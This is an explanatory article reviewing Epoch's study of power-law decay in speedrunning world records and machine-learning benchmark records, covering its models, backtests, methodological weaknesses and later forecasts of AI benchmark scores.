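# Epoch's speedrunning study: can power laws forecast records in machine learning?

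## Why study video-game records to forecast machine learning?

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) is a paper by Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence. Speedrunning is finishing a video game as fast as possible. Erdil and Sevilla found a pattern in how speedrunning records improve, used it to build a forecasting model, and then applied a similar model to the scores of machine-learning systems. Erdil had the idea, ran the analyses and wrote the first draft. Sevilla, who had begun his own work on speedruns two years earlier, supervised and edited.

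Epoch hoped the study would inform two questions about AI: how records on machine-learning tests progress, and how plausible sudden large jumps are. The second question relates to the debate over AI "takeoff", which AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on the future of AI, describes roughly as AI's passage from having a small influence in the world to having an overwhelming one. In a hard or fast takeoff, this change is abrupt. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slow takeoff is more likely, because somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI system before anybody builds the system itself. By "slow", Christiano meant that world economic output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Test scores don't measure economic output, so data on records bear on this debate only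 indirectly, by showing how often progress on a measurable task jumps ahead of its trend.

Historians of technology offer some evidence of that kind. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs, and found that 20 contained at least one jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. But the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. A large collection of records chosen without regard to jumps would allow a less biased estimate.

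### Speedruns and benchmarks

Speedrunners compete in categories, each of which is one game played under one agreed set of rules, with its own list of world records. One category may require the player to collect every item, while another allows any route to the end. A new record may beat the old one by a tiny margin. Gameplay's *Speedrun Science* recounts how a player called Kosmic finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes 55.913 seconds in September 2018, a record that led people to consider 4:55 an unbreakable barrier. In April 2021 another player, Niftski, set a record of 4:54.948, which was less than a second, or about 0.3%, faster than Kosmic's time.

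A benchmark is a fixed test, such as a set of photographs to classify, that researchers use to score machine-learning systems. A new best score is a state-of-the-art (SOTA) improvement, which corresponds to a new world record in speedrunning.

Records on machine learning benchmarks are hard to study, partly because the benchmarks use different scales. Researchers may count points in a game, the fraction of tasks solved or the number of objects classified correctly, and a gain on one scale has no obvious equivalent on another. Benchmark histories are also short. Erdil and Sevilla put the longest at around 15 improvements, and Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a web summary of their paper, mentions around a dozen. With so few data points, it is hard to tell a gradual slowdown from a run of bad luck.

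Speedruns avoid both difficulties. The website speedrun.com keeps dated leaderboards that anyone can download through a public interface. Every category uses the same measure, time, and a popular one can have 50 records or more. Erdil and Sevilla consider the records from about 2010 onwards quite reliable. They hoped to develop a method on speedruns, where data are plentiful, and then apply it to machine-learning benchmarks, where data are scarce. That plan depends on the two kinds of record behaving alike, which readers of Sevilla's early work disputed.

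### Power laws and forecast errors

The regularity in question is power-law decay. Number the records in a category 1, 2, 3 and so on, and call this number the record index, t. Under power-law decay, improvements shrink in proportion to t raised to a negative power:

improvement = A × t^β

Here A is the size of the first improvement, and β, the decay exponent, is negative. The more negative β is, the faster improvements shrink. For a first improvement of 10%, the table compares two power laws to exponential decay, in which each improvement is half the previous one.

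| Record index (t) | Power law, β = −1 | Power law, β = −0.5 | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 7.1% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 1% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | practically zero |

A power law falls steeply at first and then flattens, so even the hundredth record still brings a visible gain. Plotting the logarithm of the improvement against the logarithm of t gives a straight line with slope β, which makes a power law easy to spot and fit.

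Erdil and Sevilla use backtests to find out whether such a fit has any predictive value. In a backtest, the forecaster fits a model to part of the historical data and predicts the rest. The forecasts are usually compared with the zero-improvement baseline, which is the forecast that the current record will not change. Over a few weeks, this baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because in many weeks nobody breaks the record, and late in a category's life a new record may be only slightly faster than the last.

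The study scores forecasts by two measures of average error. The L1 error is the average size of the misses. The L2 error is the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. If four forecasts miss by 1, 1, 1 and 5 percentage points, the L1 error is 2 points and the L2 error is about 2.6. If all four missed by 2 points, both errors would be 2. A model can therefore forecast ordinary records well and still have a high L2 error because of a few big surprises.

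### Sevilla's 2021 analysis

Sevilla began studying speedruns as a doctoral student at Aberdeen, where he was working on Bayesian reasoning (*My first PhD year*). His *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* (2021) covered 1,462 runs across 15 games and 22 categories, using a snapshot of the data from 30 July 2021. He thought the subject could help researchers understand scientific discovery, AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and the statistics of extreme values. In *Some research ideas in forecasting* (2022), he still recommended speedrunning to other researchers as a setting that combines luck, improvement over time and scientific discovery.

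Most categories showed diminishing returns. Some instead showed a series of cascades, in which progress slowed, sped up, presumably because somebody had discovered a new trick, and then slowed again. Sevilla tried to forecast the records by linear extrapolation over time, but could not beat a baseline that assumed no improvement.

Sevilla posted the results online and asked for suggestions. One reader pointed out that plotting raw times builds in diminishing returns. If the first run takes 60 seconds and the next takes 15, the second run saves 45 seconds, and no later run can save more than 15. The reader proposed dividing the first time by the current one. On that scale the two runs score 1 and 4, a later run of one second would score 60, and returns need not diminish. Sevilla redrew the data this way and aligned the starting dates. Some categories now showed S-curves, with a phase of increasing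 returns before the slowdown, but extrapolation over time still performed worse than the baseline.

The advance came when another reader plotted the curves against the record index instead of the date, on a logarithmic scale, and found them fairly consistent with one another. Sevilla noticed that the new plot could be used to predict how much a record would fall if people put in enough effort to break it, but not how much it would fall by next month. When he plotted the records against dates again, the correlation was far weaker. He then regressed improvements on the record index, with logarithms on both axes, and this time his forecasts of the last record in each category beat the baseline.

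Sevilla concluded that the date is a poor predictor and that the index works because it stands in for something else, presumably the total number of runs attempted. There is also a theoretical reason to expect attempts to matter more than dates. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) explains that if attempts are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, the nth attempt has a 1/n probability of setting a record, regardless of how much time has passed. Players would then set records faster in a popular game than in an obscure one simply because more people play it.

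This is difficult to check against speedruns. Speedrun.com could supply the number of submitted runs, but many runners submit only their personal bests, and the site's statistics combine all of a game's categories. Sevilla had not measured cumulative effort, so it remained a plausible but untested interpretation.

Later evidence from other fields partly supports using the number of records as a measure of effort. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) counted both attempts and records in nine domains, including 385 AI tasks but not speedruns. The average number of records grew less than proportionally with the number of attempts, but faster than the logarithmic growth expected if attempts were independent draws. In their model, the number of records after n attempts grows roughly as n/ln n, so going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 multiplies it by about 7.5. But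 the variance of the count grew approximately as the square of its mean, so tasks with the same number of attempts can have very different numbers of records. If speedruns behave similarly, the record index follows effort on average but is only a rough gauge of it in any single game.

### Are speedruns like technologies?

The reader who had proposed the ratio also doubted that much could be learned about technology from speedruns. In many of Sevilla's categories, the best run was less than three times as fast as the first, and the reader suspected that improvement was capped at three- or fourfold, whereas technologies have improved by several orders of magnitude. A comparison of 171 series of records by Berdahl and colleagues gives this doubt some support. They found that games, a group that included Minesweeper and cup stacking, improved faster per record than most sports but more slowly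 than technologies. Technological records also tended to accelerate, unlike those in other domains.

Sevilla welcomed the reader's suggestions and adopted the ratio, but cautioned that the first run is an unreliable reference point because it may only reflect whoever first thought to submit one. He did not dispute the gap in scale. That gap matters less for the paper than it would for a forecast of computing costs, for example, because benchmark error rates and completion times both have a lower limit of zero. In this respect, a benchmark is more like a speedrun category than an open-ended technology. The objection is much stronger against using a speedrunning curve to infer the pace of AI as a whole.

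A separate worry was that a human world record reflects players' execution as well as their discoveries. New techniques make a game faster to finish but often harder to play, so a good run takes more attempts, and some tricks demand more precision than humans can manage. A slowdown in records might therefore mean that players have run out of ideas, or only that they cannot yet carry out the ideas they have. The commenter who raised this recommended looking at tool-assisted speedruns, in which software lets the player enter each input more precisely than anyone could in live play. Cold Takes' *Tool assisted speedrunning* quotes a description of the practice as research into "the theoretical limits of the games".

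Sevilla agreed and said he would be quite interested in such data; he had already listed a dataset of tool-assisted records among his possible next steps. The 2023 paper does not separate discovery from execution, which would hardly be possible with a list of records alone. Berdahl and colleagues found the same limitation with marathons. The course record in New York fell by 15% in its first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40. The record alone suggests stagnation, but it does not show that the finishing times of the top 100 runners kept changing throughout, or that the gap between the leaders and the rest of that group widened after 1983. Two series of records can follow the same power law for quite different reasons, and if the reasons differ between games and machine learning, the power law may hold in one and fail in the other.

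### How large, and when

Erdil and Sevilla explicitly split the task into predicting the size of the next improvement and predicting when it will come, as Sevilla's experience in 2021 had suggested. A forecast for a given date needs both. If the next record is likely to take 2% off the time, and there is an even chance that exactly one record falls within eight weeks, the expected improvement over those eight weeks is 1%.

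The zero-improvement baseline is much easier to beat when forecasting the size of the next improvement than when forecasting the record on a given date. A size forecast assumes that someone has set a new record, so predicting no change is always wrong, by exactly the size of the improvement. For a given date, the baseline is exactly right whenever nobody breaks the record before then. Sevilla's regression on the record index had beaten the baseline only at predicting size. Beating it at a fixed horizon remained an open problem, and Erdil and Sevilla returned to it in 2023 for horizons such as four or eight weeks.

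Epoch's study is mostly about the size of record improvements and uses a relatively simple regression for their timing. Timing may well be harder to predict. Yin and Wang found that in all nine domains they studied, new records came in bursts separated by long periods without any, and that the longer a record had stood, the more additional attempts it usually took to break it. Recent history therefore helps predict the near future, but over longer spans the bursts and stalls compound, and progress on tasks within the same field diverges widely.

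## How well does a power law predict speedrun records?

Erdil and Sevilla began with the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com as of 14 October 2022 and kept every category with at least 50 records, which left 25 categories and 1,731 records, about 69 per category. Before fitting a model, they averaged the improvements at each record index across categories. On logarithmic axes, the averages lay close to a straight line, and the spread between categories was about the same late in their histories as early on.

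### The model

Erdil and Sevilla described each category with the equation

log log(R_t / R_{t+1}) = α + β log t + noise

R_t is the time of the t-th record, and all logarithms are natural. The inner logarithm, log(R_t / R_{t+1}), measures the improvement from one record to the next. For small improvements, it almost equals the percentage of time saved. Cutting a run from 100 seconds to 99, a saving of 1%, is an improvement of 1.005% in log terms. The outer logarithm turns the power law into a straight line. The first improvement is typically e^α, and β is the decay exponent. The noise is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. Because it is added to a logarithm, it multiplies the improvement, which may therefore be twice or half the expected size.

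For the first ten records in each category, the average coefficients were α = −2.029 and β = −1.297. At t = 1, log t is zero, so the median improvement is e^−2.029 = 0.131, or about 13% in log terms, which would cut a one-hour record to 52.6 minutes. At t = 10, the median is 0.131 × 10^−1.297 = 0.0066, or 0.66%, which is 24 seconds off an hour. The noise is large, with a standard deviation of 0.89, or a factor of about 2.4, so in a category with average coefficients, roughly two-thirds of the improvements at t = 10 would lie between 0.27% and 1.6%.

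*The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* shows how much progress on a speedrun record can slow. According to Kotaku, the first completed speedrun took 3 hours, 39 minutes and 39 seconds, and a week after the game's release the record was 58:01. Nintendo Life's *Zelda Breath of the Wild Speedrun World Record Now Belongs to Koroks* (2022) reports that the record was down to 24:10 by June 2022. The latest improvement had been five seconds, or 0.34%.

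Early progress in that game was much faster than the average coefficients imply, so a single α and β can't fit every category. But estimating them separately for each category is risky when records are few. Suppose the first improvement is 5% and the second, by luck, is 8%. A line through those two points has a β of +0.68, and extending it would predict that the fiftieth improvement halves the record.

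Erdil and Sevilla addressed this with a random effects model, which gives each category its own α and β but assumes that all the αs come from one normal distribution and all the βs from another. The model estimates the mean and spread of each distribution from all 25 categories. Each category's estimate then falls between the value fitted to its own records and the group average, and it is closer to the average when those records are few or erratic. In the example, the model would move β from +0.68 towards −1.3. The model still allows for real differences between categories, since the estimated standard deviation of β across them was about 0.33.

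### The backtest on record sizes

Ten records contain nine improvements, so the model was fitted to 225 improvements. Erdil and Sevilla used it to predict the 1,481 that followed, and compared it with three alternatives. The first was the zero-improvement baseline. The second was a "fixed effects" model, which uses the same equation but fits it to a single category. The third was an exponential moving average, which predicts that the next improvement will resemble recent ones and gives the latest the most weight.

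The single-category fit and the moving average had an advantage because they could use every record before the one being forecast, while the random effects model used only the first ten in each category. Erdil and Sevilla also chose the moving average's decay rate in hindsight to minimize its error.

| Forecast | L2 error | L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 3.332% | 0.768% |
| Random effects | 3.203% | 0.591% |
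| Single-category fit | 3.221% | 0.615% |
| Best moving average | 3.319% | 0.678% |

The random effects model reduced the L1 error by 23% relative to the baseline, but the L2 error by only 4%. A few very large improvements dominate the L2 error, and every model missed them.

Even so, the L2 gain was statistically significant, with p below 10^−5. Erdil and Sevilla tested it by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples from the 1,481 forecasts and comparing the two methods' errors in each. Both methods do badly on the same records. If the model predicts an improvement of 0.7% and the actual improvement is 20%, the baseline misses by 20 points and the model by 19.3. A sample with many such jumps has a high error under both methods, but the model's error is still slightly lower. Erdil and Sevilla report that the model beat the baseline in almost every sample, though the paper gives the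 exact share only as a placeholder, "X%".

The lead over the moving average was less certain. With a p value of 0.15, a difference this large could easily be due to chance, and Erdil and Sevilla acknowledge that it is not statistically significant. They still consider the result promising because their model used much less data.

They also repeated the test with different cutoffs. The table gives the L2 error when forecasting starts after the first K records.

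| K | No improvement | Random effects | Single-category fit | Best moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.546% | 3.285% | 3.538% | 3.790% |
| 5 | 3.314% | 3.163% | 3.173% | 3.447% |
| 10 | 3.332% | 3.203% | 3.221% | 3.319% |
| 20 | 1.346% | 1.224% | 1.225% | 1.268% |
| 30 | 1.357% | 1.272% | 1.252% | 1.281% |

Pooling helps most at K = 3, where the single-category fit is barely better than the baseline and the moving average is worse. By K = 20 the pooled and single-category fits are nearly tied, and at K = 30 the single-category fit is better. One would expect this if each category has its own power law, because 30 records are enough to estimate a category's coefficients.

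The baseline's error falls by more than half between K = 10 and K = 20. The sample sizes and errors imply that about 86% of its squared error at K = 10 came from the first ten held-back improvements in each category, which made up only 17% of the test. The headline L2 comparison therefore depends mostly on records 11 to 20.

### How hard was the baseline to beat?

Because all 1,481 held-back items are improvements, any forecast between zero and twice the actual improvement beats the baseline. Predicting a 0.01% improvement every time would almost always beat it, and the difference would be highly significant in a bootstrap test, even though the forecasts would be nearly useless.

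A slightly better constant forecast would have achieved much of the L2 gain. The baseline's L1 error of 0.768% is the average improvement in the test. Predicting 0.768% every time would have produced an L2 error of about 3.24% (the square root of 3.332² − 0.768²), about 70% of the way from the baseline to the random effects model. Nobody could have known that average in advance, but most of the model's L2 gain evidently required no knowledge of how improvements shrink. The L1 result is better evidence for the power law, because most late improvements are well below the average and a constant forecast of 0.768% would overshoot them.

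The choice of categories is another problem. Erdil and Sevilla only included categories with at least 50 records, but a forecaster looking at a category's tenth record doesn't know whether it will ever reach 50. Games that players abandoned after 15 records, or in which they quickly ran out of ideas, are missing. It isn't clear whether this made the sizes easier or harder to predict. They got similar results from a larger set of 53 categories, drawn from the 1,000 most popular games, but these also had at least 50 records each.

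The pooled fit also ignores dates. It combines the first ten records of every category, so a forecast for an old game can draw on records set years later in a newer one, which nobody could have done at the time. This may not matter if the coefficients are similar in every era, but the backtest can't show whether they are. The bootstrap also treats the 1,481 forecasts as independent, although they come from categories in only 25 games. If the fit for one category is poor, dozens of forecasts may be wrong in the same way. Resampling whole categories would have been a stricter test.

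*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes a related problem with choosing test cases by their outcomes. If people check forecasts only after extreme events, even the most skilful forecasts available can look bad, which gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate the chance of extremes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what they predicted and comparing each group with its average outcome. For speedruns, one could collect all the forecasts of a 1% improvement over the next two months and compare them with the average improvement, including records that nobody broke.

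That requires forecasts for fixed dates, which Erdil and Sevilla made in a second test.

### Forecasting eight weeks ahead

To forecast the record on a given date, Erdil and Sevilla needed a model of the time between records. They used

log(T_{t+1} − T_t) = ζ + γt + noise

where T_t is the date of the t-th record, ζ sets the typical length of the first gap, and γ determines how quickly the gaps grow. They fitted this equation to one category at a time, using only the records set so far. If γ came out positive, they drew future gaps from the fitted equation. If not, the equation would imply that gaps stay the same or shrink exponentially, so they drew at random from the category's past gaps instead. They describe this rule as crude but say it works well in practice.

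Each simulation alternated between drawing a gap and drawing an improvement from the single-category power law. Erdil and Sevilla started one simulation at every record from the 15th to the 45th in each category, for a total of 775 starting points. They then compared the simulated record eight weeks later with the real one.

The L2 error was 3.17%, about a fifth lower than the baseline's 3.99% (p < 10^−6). This reduction was much larger than in the test of sizes. The method did not pool data across categories, so it used no information from other games' futures. It also solved the problem that Sevilla's extrapolations had failed to solve in 2021.

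But the test still favours the model somewhat. Every forecast begins on the day of a new record, and Yin and Wang found that records in other fields tend to come in bursts. If speedrun records do too, a forecast of "no change" is especially likely to be wrong just after a record has been set. A record that stands for two years also supplies only one starting point, whereas a forecaster who checked weekly would have made about a hundred forecasts in that time, and "no change" would have been right for most of them. And because every category eventually reached 50 records, at least five more always followed the start of a forecast. Starting the forecasts on randomly chosen dates would have removed the advantage of starting on record days.

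Erdil and Sevilla report neither an L1 error nor a comparison with a moving average for this test. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the power law, how much from the model of time gaps, and how much from simply expecting some improvement.

### Why do improvements shrink this way?

A power law can forecast records even if nobody knows what causes it. The simplest candidate explanation is repeated sampling, in which attempts are independent draws from a fixed distribution of times. This can reproduce the sizes of the improvements. Erdil and Sevilla show that β would be −1 if the logarithms of the times came from a Gumbel distribution, which is standard in the statistics of extremes.

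The number of attempts between records tends to grow. Suppose 10% of attempts would beat the current record. Beating it takes ten attempts on average, and the new record will on average be in the best 5%, so the next one takes about 20. Over many records, the gaps typically grow somewhat faster than this doubling, by a factor of about e, or 2.7, per record. This is because each new record multiplies the proportion of attempts good enough to beat it by a random factor whose natural logarithm averages −1.

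At that rate, a fiftieth record would typically take about 10^21 attempts. The gaps between real records are roughly constant or grow slowly, and Erdil and Sevilla reject constant-rate sampling just from looking at the data. Berdahl and colleagues likewise found that independent draws from a fixed distribution reproduced almost none of their 171 series.

The idea might still work if the number of attempts grows over time. The economist Charles Jones has modelled innovation as a search through combinations of ideas, in which each additional idea doubles the number of combinations to try. Attempts then grow exponentially, and records can arrive at a steady pace. Erdil and Sevilla object that anyone free to choose both the distribution and the rate of sampling can fit any series of records, so the theory explains little. Berdahl and colleagues tested a version in which the population of competitors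 grows exponentially. They could not reject its predicted pattern of waiting times in about two-thirds of their series, but the growth rates they inferred were at most 0.8%, so they concluded that other factors were also involved.

Yin and Wang's theory instead drops the assumption that attempts are independent. In their model, an attempt either starts from scratch or changes one component of the best existing solution. Once somebody has improved one component, the search moves to another, where progress may be easier, so records come faster than they would if attempts were independent.

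Speedrunners seem to build on each other's runs. Nintendo Life noted that the 24:10 run in *Breath of the Wild* used many of the same tricks as the run it beat, apparently in the same order. In the programming contests that Yin and Wang studied, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see each other's solutions as when they couldn't. But the theory mainly concerns how often people break records, and doesn't explain why the improvements should follow a power law.

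Erdil and Sevilla also considered a "resource overhang". When a popular game comes out, players may put far more effort into it than its early records require. Improvements might follow a power law while this surplus lasts and then shrink exponentially once it is gone. An equation that Jones proposed in 1995 for research and economic growth can produce this pattern. In Erdil and Sevilla's version it reads

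dS/S ∼ −S^(−φ) I^λ

where S is the current record and I is the effort going into beating it. The exponent φ governs how the difficulty of further progress depends on the record already reached, and λ governs how much extra effort helps. The equation fitted the speedrun data poorly, which made Erdil and Sevilla doubt the explanation.

That failure is weak evidence against the equation, because nobody has a good measure of the effort that goes into a speedrun. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes the same difficulty in research on innovation. As a basic test of any measure of effort, it requires that the data rule out λ = 0, which would mean that effort makes no difference. Often no available measure passes. A poor fit may therefore mean that the equation is wrong, or only that I, the measure of effort, is wrong.

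### Trend breaks

None of the forecasting models in the paper allows for a trend break, in which a category that had been progressing slowly suddenly speeds up. This happened in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*. Kotaku recounts that runners spent four years trying to get below 17 minutes before reaching 16:58. Then somebody found a way to alter the game's memory and jump straight to the closing credits. The next record was 13:48, an improvement of nearly 19%, and the same player soon lowered it to 12:59.

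Such jumps may be a normal part of cumulative work. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) distinguished tweaks, which are small changes to the leading entry, from leaps, which depart sharply from it. Successful tweaks outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1, and the leaps varied much more in performance. A power law with ordinary noise suits a long run of tweaks, but after a leap it keeps predicting smaller and smaller improvements, even though the new approach may have made many easy ones possible.

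Erdil and Sevilla tried hidden Markov models, which let a series switch between unobserved states, such as slow and fast progress. The fitted models tended to become deterministic, and their performance depended heavily on what the researchers assumed about the hidden state. The simple regression did at least as well. The models also had little data to learn from, since only a few of the 25 categories showed a trend break and none clearly showed two.

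Players can keep a break out of a category's data by banning the trick that would cause it, but a later discovery may still cause another. Scott (2024), in *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina*, reports that memory manipulation had brought the unrestricted *Ocarina of Time* record down to 3:50.95, while the busiest community of runners competed in a category that bans one form of it. In that category, a near-perfect run had set a record of 12:57 in May 2023. A runner found a different route in January 2024, and by late February the record was down to 10:52.85 and runners were breaking it almost daily.

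## Does the method work on machine-learning benchmarks?

Erdil and Sevilla took their benchmark results from Papers with Code, a website that collected machine-learning papers and their reported scores. Their data end in November 2021. They kept only measures of accuracy, precision or error that run from 0% to 100%, which gave them 1,552 state-of-the-art improvements across 435 benchmarks, or about 3.6 per benchmark. The longest series had 13 improvements, while the speedrun categories averaged 68 improvements each.

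The paper also states that every benchmark in the final dataset had eight or more records. That can't be right if "records" means state-of-the-art results, because 435 benchmarks with at least seven improvements each would have more than 3,000 in total. The eight-record minimum may have counted every result on a benchmark, including those that didn't beat the previous best, but the paper doesn't explain this.

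For the forecasting test, Erdil and Sevilla used only the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements. The other 181 had one or two each.

### Measuring improvements in log odds

The speedrun model measures an improvement by the ratio of the old time to the new one. Error rates need a different scale because they can't exceed 100%. Erdil and Sevilla converted each error rate p into log odds, log(p/(1−p)). An error rate of 50% has log odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6.

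On this scale, an improvement of 0.41 cuts the odds of an error by a third. It lowers an error rate from 50% to 40%, from 10% to 6.9%, or from 1% to 0.67%. When errors are rare, the measure is almost the same as the ratio used for speedruns. Erdil and Sevilla tried no other conversion, to avoid tailoring the model to the data.

The rest of the model has the same form as before:

log(L_t − L_{t+1}) = α + β log t + noise

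Here L_t is the log odds of the t-th record's error rate. The fitted averages were α = −1.545 and β = −0.573, so the median first improvement is e^−1.545 = 0.213, and later ones shrink in proportion to t^−0.573. The table shows a benchmark that starts with an error rate of 50% and improves by the median amount with each record.

| Improvement | Size in log odds | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
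| 1st | 0.213 | 44.7% |
| 2nd | 0.143 | 41.2% |
| 5th | 0.085 | 34.3% |
| 10th | 0.057 | 27.3% |
| 13th | 0.049 | 24.3% |

Real benchmarks would improve much less regularly. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.08, so about a third of improvements are more than 2.9 times the median or less than 1/2.9 of it. The distribution is also skewed, so the mean improvement is about 1.8 times the median. Thirteen improvements of mean size would take the error rate from 50% to about 12%, half the rate in the table.

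This model is less flexible than the one for speedruns because each benchmark has its own α but all share a single β. Erdil and Sevilla found that letting β vary made the model harder to fit and did not improve the forecasts. Forcing every benchmark to have the same α made the forecasts worse. The data could therefore show that some benchmarks improve in larger steps than others, but not whether their improvements shrink at different rates.

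### The test on the last improvement

Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of the 254 benchmarks, fitted the model to the remaining 967 improvements, and used it to predict those held back. They also tried a version with exponential decay, which replaces log t with t in the equation, so each improvement is typically a fixed fraction of the one before.

| Forecast | L2 error | L1 error |
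|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Power-law decay | 16.93% | 10.61% |

The power law reduced the L2 error by 30% and the L1 error by 37% relative to the baseline, compared with 4% and 23% in the speedrun test. The 30% reduction in L2 error was statistically significant (p < 10^−5).

The paper doesn't specify the unit of these percentages. They are probably hundredths of a log-odds unit, because the fitted model implies that the last improvements averaged a little under 0.2 log-odds units, close to the baseline's L1 error of 16.9%. At an error rate of 50%, an improvement of 0.169 would lower the error rate by about four percentage points.

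However, most of the gain in L2 error did not require a power law. As in the speedrun test, the baseline's L1 error equals the average improvement, here 16.9%. Predicting 16.9% for every benchmark would have produced an L2 error of about 17.1% (the square root of 24.04² − 16.9²), slightly better than exponential decay and nearly as good as the power law.

A forecaster at the time could instead have used the average of earlier improvements, but the paper doesn't compare the model with that forecast or with a moving average, which Erdil and Sevilla considered tricky to construct from so few records. The test therefore shows that the model beats a forecast of zero, but not that knowing a benchmark's history or the record index helps much.

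### Diminishing returns of an unknown form

The main evidence that improvements shrink is the fitted β, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.686 to −0.460, well below zero. This is a stronger finding than shrinking gains in raw percentages would be. Below an error rate of 50%, equal steps in log odds already produce smaller and smaller gains in percentage points, and the negative β means the steps themselves shrink too.

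Telling a power law from exponential decay is much harder with series this short. Under the fitted power law, the first five improvements have relative sizes of 1, 0.67, 0.53, 0.45 and 0.40. An exponential curve that falls by 20% each time gives 0.93, 0.74, 0.60, 0.48 and 0.38. The noise would easily hide these differences. By the thirteenth improvement the curves are far apart, at 0.23 for the power law and 0.06 for the exponential, but hardly any benchmarks in the dataset had that many improvements.

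The paper is not entirely consistent about which version is better. It calls the comparison too noisy to tell, but adds that the small differences in error become statistically significant at strict thresholds. It concludes overall that "our dataset is inadequate to answer the question". That is the safer conclusion, because a significant difference in predicting one more record is weak evidence about the shape of the whole curve.

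### What the test leaves out

As with speedruns, the pooled fit did not account for dates, so a forecast of a record set in 2017 could depend on coefficients estimated partly from other benchmarks' results in 2021. A stricter test would fit the model only to results published by a chosen date, then predict later results.

The last improvement may also be unusually large. Nobody had beaten it by November 2021, and large improvements might stand longer because they are harder to beat. The 254 forecasts are not fully independent, since one new system can set records on several benchmarks at once.

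The paper forecasts speedrun records eight weeks ahead, but it doesn't make similar forecasts for machine-learning benchmarks because it doesn't model the time between benchmark records. Forecasting a benchmark score at the end of next year therefore requires another method.

### Forecasting scores by date

In February 2025, researchers published forecasts, with dates attached, for AI agents, language models running in software that lets them use tools and work through a task in steps. They compared six methods that predicted benchmark scores from combinations of a model's release date, its training computation, and two general measures of ability. One measure was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, was the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination that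 captures the most variation between models.

The researchers backtested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. The best method first predicted PC-1 from the release date, then predicted the benchmark score from PC-1. Using Elo instead of PC-1 worked almost as well. Because the calculation starts with a date, it can give a score for any future date, but only if the trend in general ability continues.

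The team then tested 17 models as agents on two benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. They predicted that in early 2026 agents with a simple set-up would solve about 55% of these problems and the best agents would solve 87%, although one passage of their paper gives 85% for the best agents.

The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey, so the forecast was about six percentage points too high. Predicting no change from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 model had already scored would have been only slightly worse, at about nine points too low. The best agents passed the forecast of 87% within a few months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reports a score of 93.9%.

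Even this comparison depends on how people run the test. Epoch AI's model page for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, listed 83% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, so by that measure no listed model had reached the forecast level.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, gives an example of how changing a test can distort a trend. The research group METR estimates AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a person would take to do a task that the system completes half the time. Seven systems had results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test. When one system's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was on average 2.3 times as long on the new one. Anyone who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake a change in the test for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to measure the difference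 precisely, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31.

People can also forecast scores without a formal model. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, 421 forecasters, many of them early in AI careers, predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. The table shows their median forecasts. Starting scores include o3's results where they appear in the review.

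| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change, usually by a wide margin. But no change is a very weak baseline over a year of rapid progress, though not over a few weeks of speedrunning. The survey median or a simple extrapolation of recent scores would be a more useful comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey median was 88%, almost the same as the researchers' forecast of 87%, so their method had no clear advantage there.

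### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Erdil and Sevilla pooled benchmarks by assuming that their improvements shrink in similar ways. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, pooled them by assuming that they all measure one underlying ability. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

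where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the log odds of success rise in a straight line with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, the method can compare A and C through B's scores. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so there would be enough overlap.

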